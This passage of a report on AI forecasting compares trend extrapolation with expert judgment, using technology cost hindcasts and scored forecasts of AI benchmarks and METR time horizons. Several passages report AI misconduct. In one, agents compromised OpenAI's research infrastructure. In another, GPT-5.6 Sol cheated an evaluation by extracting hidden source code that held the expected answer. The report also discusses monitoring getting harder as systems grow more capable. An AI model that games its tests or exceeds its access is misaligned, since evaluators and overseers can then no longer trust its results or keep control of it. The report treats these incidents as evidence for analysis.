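In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that forecasters who extrapolate from AI's present abilities will underestimate its future economic effect, because most of that effect will come from tasks AI can't yet do at all.

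His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of what existed at the time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do a task only if a programmer had specified what to do in every contingency, and deep learning proved them wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation.

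Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that 23% of it would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all work. Cutting the cost of that work by about 15% gives a total gain of under 1%. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for whatever AI can do in ten years.

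For tasks that AI can't do, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. By his estimate, people already have enough computing power to match a brain's lifetime of learning, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10^45 FLOP to find one, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between the developers' total and evolution's. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the remaining 15 or more orders of magnitude, which gives them about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than 10%, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

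This is another biological anchor, and again nobody can check the requirement. It also relies on extrapolation, since the thousandfold growth is a projection of compute. Still, Erdil is right that a trend line is of little use when a score is at or near zero. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored just 12% on their benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, biology and law. If the best score was 5% a year earlier, a straight line would take more than five years to reach 50%, while a curve based on the odds of success would take about two.

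Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with some competence, so his objection is weaker against forecasts of an automated coder, which extend trends in software, than against forecasts for the whole economy. Naam's objection is strongest over the next year or two, when a forecaster might mistake a benchmark result for what AI can do in an office. The two errors go in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

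### From ability to harm

The gap between benchmarks and real work may be smaller for some dangerous abilities. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked, so hacking is easy to test and train. Judgement about research is much harder to score, and forecasts of AI taking over AI research depend more heavily on it. The same benchmark trend could therefore be a good guide to the risk from hacking but a poor one to the risk from automated AI research.

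Even a perfect forecast of an AI system's abilities would leave out its tendencies, its safeguards, who has access to it and how society responds. Google DeepMind's safety report has separate sections on several of these factors, including tests for cheating, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and a trusted access programme.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how much can change while the capability trend continues. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it required more secure environments for its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell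 by a further 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A graph of time horizons would not show these changes, although they affect both the chance of an accident and how well restrictions work to slow AI down.

In this invented example, two forecasters accept the same trend and agree that there is an 80% chance of AI capable of catastrophic damage by 2030, but they disagree about everything after that. Each probability assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

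| Event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable of catastrophic damage by 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| Somebody tries to misuse it, or it acts against its makers' intentions | 50% | 10% |
| Safeguards and limits on access fail | 60% | 20% |
| Defenders and governments fail to contain the damage | 70% | 30% |
| **Chance of catastrophe by this route** | **17%** | **0.5%** |

The estimates differ by a factor of 35, although the forecasters would draw the same graph. If both forecasters halved the first row because of Naam's figures, their totals would fall to about 8% and 0.24%, and would still differ by about the same factor.

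Real disagreements are similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's evidence as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself within a year. If it happens that fast, he expects it to go badly and probably kill everyone, though he allows that companies could stop or progress could hit a bottleneck. OpenAI also expects rapid progress and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, but it is pursuing automated research partly in the hope that the same systems can help solve the safety problem.

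Rising capability can also change the probabilities in the lower rows of the table. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, which would make safeguards more likely to fail. Better AI could also strengthen defences, as the company hopes. A forecaster who extrapolates capability therefore has to estimate how each of the other probabilities will change as capability grows, and there is far less past data on those probabilities.

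## How has trend extrapolation done for other technologies?

Most AI forecasts can't be checked yet, but price data for solar panels, chemicals and computer chips go back decades. Researchers can take the data available in, say, 1985, extend the trend, and compare it with what happened next. In these tests, called hindcasts, simple trend lines have done fairly well, and they have usually been more accurate than experts in the few direct comparisons. The tests only cover how cheap or capable a technology becomes, which is the first step in a risk forecast.

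### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

**cost = *B* × e^(−*rt*)**

Here *B* is the starting cost, *r* the rate of improvement and *t* the time in years. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes, replaces time with experience:

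**cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)**

In this formula *x* is the number of units produced so far, and *w* determines how much the cost falls each time that total doubles.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If production *x* grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *r* = *wg*. Solar panels, for example, got about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled about every three years, so their price fell by about 27% per doubling. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually had errors in the same direction and of similar size.

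Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. If production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs, while Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which was right. AI forecasters face a similar choice. If companies stopped increasing their spending on compute, METR's trend line would continue as before, but the AI Futures Model, which is based on effective compute, would predict slower progress.

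Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. More complicated formulas did no better. One that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They blamed overfitting, in which a formula's extra parameters match chance patterns in the past data.

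Moore's law has also done well at predicting the number of transistors on a chip, its original subject. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted the law to data from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range.

### How quickly do errors grow?

An ordinary trend line assumes that after an unusually bad year, costs will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that a bad year raises all later costs too. Their model is a random walk with drift:

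***y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ**

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past *m* years. The expected squared error *τ* years ahead, in units of the estimated *K*², is

**(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)**

The first *τ* in the second bracket represents the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The *τ*²/*m* term represents the effect of error in the estimated growth rate, which increases with each year after the forecast but shrinks with more past data. The fraction at the front accounts for error in estimating *K*. It equals 2 with five years of past changes and 1.15 with sixteen.

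The table leaves out that fraction and gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of past changes | With 20 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The two sources of error are equal when *τ* = *m*. If a forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, error in the estimated growth rate therefore matters more than future shocks. In this model, measuring more often within the same period doesn't improve the estimate of the growth rate, which depends only on the first and last costs. If METR tested twenty more AI models from the past two years, it would learn more about the size of the shocks but little about the long-run rate.

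Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to good and bad years coming in runs, and added a correction. They chose the correction's strength to match the errors, so the good final fit is partly a result of that choice. The strength they needed was much greater than the average they measured in the individual technologies. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trends predicted.

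The formula also gives a rough idea of how far off a forecast date for AI might be. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and *K* was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If METR's original trend is equally volatile, a forecast four years ahead from six years of data would typically be wrong by about two years, or two and a half with the correction for runs. Extrapolating the seven-month trend gave a date of around 2029 for week-long tasks, about two years after models managed them. That error is about the typical size, though the comparison is loose because METR measures task lengths, not costs.

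Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to the 16 years of changes they tested in most detail. This is a reason to be wary of fitting AI trends only to data since 2024. But old data can mislead after a real change in the trend. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, found that progress sped up around 2010. Its central forecast uses the growth in payloads since then and predicts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 now to $300 in 2040. So far, recent data have been the better guide for AI too.

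### Trends against experts

The most direct comparison of trend extrapolation with expert judgment is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). Meng, Way and colleagues took six energy technologies whose future costs experts had forecast in surveys. They made their own forecasts from past data using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared both sets with the actual costs in 2019.

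The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally too narrow. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the researchers' institutes, the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods usually predicted costs that were too high. Meng and colleagues thought government policies and market changes had probably sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which would make the six results less independent than they look. For this reason, and because the forecasts covered at most ten years, the researchers warned against assuming that models generally beat experts.

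Experts may do better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its final cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers use these ratings to choose a learning rate from the record of similar technologies. In a test on wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%.

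Other researchers have scored published forecasts of when an event would happen, which is closer to what AI forecasters predict. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of such forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall and were better than experts at predicting when an event would happen, though experts were better at predicting whether it would. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up with 1,055 verified forecasts, in which extrapolating numerical trends again beat relying on opinion.

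Success rates were still low. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed by no more than 30% of its length, or three years for a ten-year forecast. By that standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

Kott and Perconti's results look far better than Fye and colleagues'. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and tested it by 2020. A 1995 prediction for 2020 that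 came true in 2005 would get full marks from them but fail Fye and colleagues' test because it came true too early. Most of the predictions were also expert judgements, so they are weak evidence about extrapolation.

Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles. An earlier study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), had a similar result. It reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those for computers and communications. The author attributed the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in those fields in 1967.

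*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from farming to space travel. Trend analysis was again more accurate than expert opinion, and events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. But this time, forecasts made more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those made ten years ahead.

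Open Philanthropy, the funder, still concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it had learned little, mainly because old forecasts were often vague, rarely stated how confident the forecaster was, and usually came without a simple baseline for comparison. Also, nobody assigned methods to questions at random. Forecasters can extrapolate only where someone has kept a series of numbers, and such subjects may be easier to predict by any method. This weakens the results of Fye and colleagues and of Mullins more than those of Meng and colleagues, who compared both methods on the same technologies.

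### Does a more complex method help?

In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple and complex forecasting methods. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance. In the 25 with numerical comparisons, complexity increased errors by 27% on average. But Green and Armstrong called a method simple if decision-makers could easily understand it, so a model that includes several causes could count as simple.

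In the early forecasting competitions run by the researcher Spyros Makridakis, simple methods did about as well as complex ones on thousands of business and economic time series. The fourth competition, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and the winner combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network. Machine-learning methods also won the fifth, in 2020, which used sales data from Walmart.

The later competition winners could learn from thousands of related series. An AI forecaster has only a few series, most of them short, so the earlier results are probably more relevant. The competitions also used much shorter horizons than most AI timelines. Still, complex methods can win with little data if they include the right cause. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study of aircraft in which a Lotka–Volterra model, originally developed for animal populations that affect each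 other's growth, beat both Moore's law and S-shaped curves.

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined past US forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that outdated core assumptions did more damage than the choice of method, and that forecasters often kept using an assumption after newer data had contradicted it. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress shows how much one input can matter. In the simplified calculation earlier in this report, correcting that estimate moved the date by more than eight years without any change to the model's structure.

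### Solar panels, aircraft and nuclear power

Official forecasts repeatedly predicted that the amount of new solar power would level off, but it kept growing, as Astral Codex Ten describes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how quickly renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic.

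But extrapolating the growth of solar power has gone wrong too. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond's simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. With 2027 about to begin, solar supplies well under a fifth of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy, so the extrapolation was far too high. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that they had no good error estimates for production.

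Airspeed records leveled off. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody was willing to pay for a successor. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted much faster aircraft.

Moore's law has a similar history, except that new innovations kept replacing old ones. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trend in chips as a series of S-curves, one for each innovation. It would have been hard to tell from the speed records or transistor counts alone which trend was about to run out of new innovations.

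The cost of nuclear power rose while the costs of most new technologies fell. In the US data that Farmer and Lafond show, the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted further rises. Experts did worse, with forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nuclear power is therefore a better argument against assuming that every new technology gets cheaper than against extrapolating a technology's own trend.

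### The technologies missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They wanted to study improving technologies, but they used each technology's full history to decide which ones qualified. A forecaster in 1985 couldn't have known which ones would still be improving years later. Their test would probably have excluded a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, even though extrapolation does badly in such cases.

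Nagy and colleagues included technologies whether or not their costs fell, but only if there were at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production. This excluded any product that companies abandoned after five years. They also noted that production rarely fell much for the technologies in their database. Both sets of hindcasts probably make trends look more durable than they are.

This bias matters less for AI than for a technology just out of the laboratory, because AI has already improved rapidly for more than a decade. But it still affects estimates of how often long-running trends stop.

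Retrospective studies can also miss important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti scored only predictions that somebody had made, so their 0.76 doesn't count these omissions. They considered them as serious as false predictions, because a country can't prepare for a weapon it hasn't anticipated. Dangerous AI abilities that no one has thought to measure pose the same problem.

### Which AI forecasts resemble the successes?

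Extrapolation has worked best when forecasters had a long series of measurements in a stable unit, such as dollars per watt, and looked ahead over a shorter period than the series covered. AI forecasts vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| What forecasters extend or estimate | Length of record | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 15 years | FLOP, which stay the same |
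| METR's time horizon since 2019 | About 7 years | Human working time, on task suites that have changed twice |
| METR's time horizon since 2024 | Between 2 and 3 years | Same as above |
| Compute needed for transformative AI | None | FLOP, but nobody can measure the requirement yet |

Training compute resembles the successful cases most closely, and its six-month doubling time has held up well. METR's longer trend is a reasonable basis for forecasts a few years ahead. A forecast for 2030 based only on data since 2024 already spans a longer period than its data, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the growth rate is the larger source of error.

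The shape of the curve is also uncertain when the record is so short. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that several defensible models gave very different cost projections even with the same learning rate. Four different growth curves likewise fitted METR's data about equally well.

Forecasts of transformative AI also need a threshold, and the hindcasts of costs don't show how well anyone can choose one. Fye and colleagues' results are more relevant because their forecasters had to predict events, and only 14% of the forecasts beyond ten years succeeded. AI may do somewhat better because it is an information technology. But Kott and Perconti couldn't explain why such technologies were easier to predict, and the forecasts they studied were about whether a system would exist, not whether it would transform the economy.

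The successful trends also needed people to keep paying for them. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Chipmakers could afford such increases for decades. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest AI training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, which means it doubles in less than ten months. If that growth continues, AI companies would reach the limit of what anyone can pay much sooner than the chip industry did, unless they find a cheaper way to keep improving their models.

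## How have AI extrapolations scored against experts and superforecasters?

Most scored AI forecasts date from 2021 or later and looked only a few years ahead. In this short record, forecasters have usually expected too little progress on benchmarks, and superforecasters have been further off than AI experts. Whether they would have done better by extrapolating a trend depends on which trend they chose.

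### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. The two that mattered most were MATH, a set of maths competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasts. The forecasters had not expected 50% on MATH until 2025. Progress was slower than they predicted on another benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with pictures altered to fool them.

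The MATH score came from one system, Minerva, whose results came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. A trend line would also have missed Minerva, because MATH scores had been rising only slowly as models grew.

The contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains some of the error. Lifland, who took part, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU but very probably not his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

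The second year went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, using past trends and a list of likely improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics. He thought these improvements could easily add 14 points on MATH, and the best score rose by 18 points, to 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and ahead of AI experts and superforecasters from another tournament. He ranked Hypermind, the platform he had used for his contest, last. Its median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. He warned that his own success rested on only two questions.

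### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the other tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had also expected spending on AI training to grow very slowly. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
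|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how far the four results had a common cause. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts, which makes the experts' view look about 65 times better. But better language models could have produced all four. If an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the joint probabilities would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the experts' advantage would be less than fourfold.

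The experts' lead on AI may also owe more to optimism about technology than to insight. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology perhaps tend to expect more from it, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

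### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In the most recent scoring, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with events since early 2025, a period in which the trend itself sped up. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who had expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

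Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also scored his own forecasts. He made the formal ones in August 2025 for a Forecasting Research Institute panel, and he expected faster progress on benchmarks than most of its members did.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
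| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd badly misjudged the growth rate on FrontierMath. He had forecast a score of 97% for 2030, so he expected the odds of a correct answer to double about every eight months from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. From the end of 2025, when the best score was 40%, to September 2026, the odds doubled about every two months. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that when the odds keep doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect the same step from 10% to reach only 12%.

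He also says his forecasts were slow because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate. Many of his numbers were a compromise between the two rates, but the faster trend continued.

The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy". Extrapolation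 could not have settled the argument, because AI had solved no Millennium problems before and there was no trend to extend.

Some forecasts were accurate or may prove too high. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

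### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* took the opposite approach and predicted that growth would accelerate. By August 2025 the scenario looked too fast. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the predicted rise. Another commenter thought GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential curve, in which that horizon would reach four hours by the end of the year.

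Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. For each of 15 numerical predictions, it compared the pace of events with the pace in its scenario, with 100% meaning that events had kept up. It found an overall pace of about 65%. The mean of the 15 was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them were about compute, which the project thought gave compute too much weight. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progression would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

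The grade has since risen to between 70% and 90%, according to a later estimate cited by Todd, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up with METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. They calculated that AI was already accelerating research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. But Naam found that the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times too long for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

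So the same scenario was too fast, roughly right or too slow, depending on the measure and the month. Its forecasters had presented it as the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so they expected progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecast for 2026 allows a cleaner comparison, because she published both the trend and her adjustment to it. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

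Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, a level the old trend would have reached around September. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that by the end of the year AI would be able to do tasks of over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure them.

METR's doubling times from January allow a fuller test. The table starts from five hours on 1 January 2026 and extends each of METR's three fits.

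| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Horizon on 20 November | Horizon on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 28 hours | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 62 hours | 85 hours |

METR's results of 20 November put the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is two and a half times what the long-run trend predicted for that date, and between the predictions of the two recent trends. Cotra's January median was closer than the long-run trend but still too low, and the result had already reached her 80th percentile with six weeks to go. Her March guess now looks too high, because getting from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months.

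These comparisons are rougher than they look because METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and the results. Cotra's median was off by a factor of 1.7, less than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gave as a plausible error in the horizons themselves. If the new suite's task times are inflated relative to the old suite's, her January forecast may have been about right.

A forecast's accuracy can also depend on how METR counts cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted, so a mid-year forecast of 24 hours would have been far too high or far too low. METR also warns that its list is not a complete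 record of the most capable models. As of its May update, it had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Cotra raised a deeper doubt about forecasts in hours. People can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces and work on them in parallel, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But if it mostly worked, the difference between a 100-hour horizon and a 1,000-hour one would matter very little.

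### Did the trend line win?

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most direct comparison between human forecasts and trend extrapolation. On the 38 questions from its tournament, it also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

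That result supports extrapolation in general, but it is weak evidence for extrapolating AI. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that then didn't happen, and both rules suit such questions. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark, so that rule's good overall score must come largely from questions on other subjects.

For AI, the trend has sometimes beaten a clever argument for leaving it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), an AI safety researcher recalled finding some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 arrived that month with 2 hours 17 minutes. Starting from the 1 hour 32 minutes that METR had measured for OpenAI's o3 in April, a seven-month doubling time gives about 2 hours 12 minutes.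 (A match that close owes something to luck, given METR's error bars.)

A year later the seven-month trend was the forecast that failed, because it was too low. Cotra beat it by adjusting upwards, and Todd's forecasts suffered because he hadn't adjusted far enough. Forecasters who used their judgement have therefore done better than the long-run trend since 2025, but extrapolating the recent trend would mostly have done better still. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted, which required the most confidence that the trend would slow, did worst.

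FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores, the time horizon and probably revenue all grew quickly after companies learned to train reasoning models on work that computers can check, so these results should not be counted as many separate successes. Forecasters got most of these questions right or wrong depending on whether they trusted the acceleration of 2024. At the start of 2025 the faster trend was about a year old, and Lindy's Law would have given it only a one-in-three chance of lasting two more years. Todd's compromise between the two rates was therefore sensible, even though it scored badly. Among his own formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within his ranges and two did not, which is too few to show much about any method.

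### From two years to twenty

An error in the growth rate that hardly matters over one year can ruin a twenty-year forecast. In the table of METR's fits, the trends since 2019 and since 2023 differ by a factor of 1.9 after one year, which is less than the possible error in the measurements. After twenty years, they differ by a factor of about 370,000. A forecaster could therefore score well in 2026 with a growth rate that is useless for 2046. The biological anchors report, one of the few long forecasts with several years of data to check it against, was wrong mainly because it used an inaccurate growth rate.

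Many people who forecast AI benchmark results poorly still expect advanced AI to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution.

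Superforecasters' record on MATH and the Olympiad is a reason to suspect these dates are too late. But "every occupation" includes much work that no benchmark covers, and the same cautious outlook did well on GDP and employment. Someone could misjudge how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right about how long it takes to replace a good lawyer or manager.

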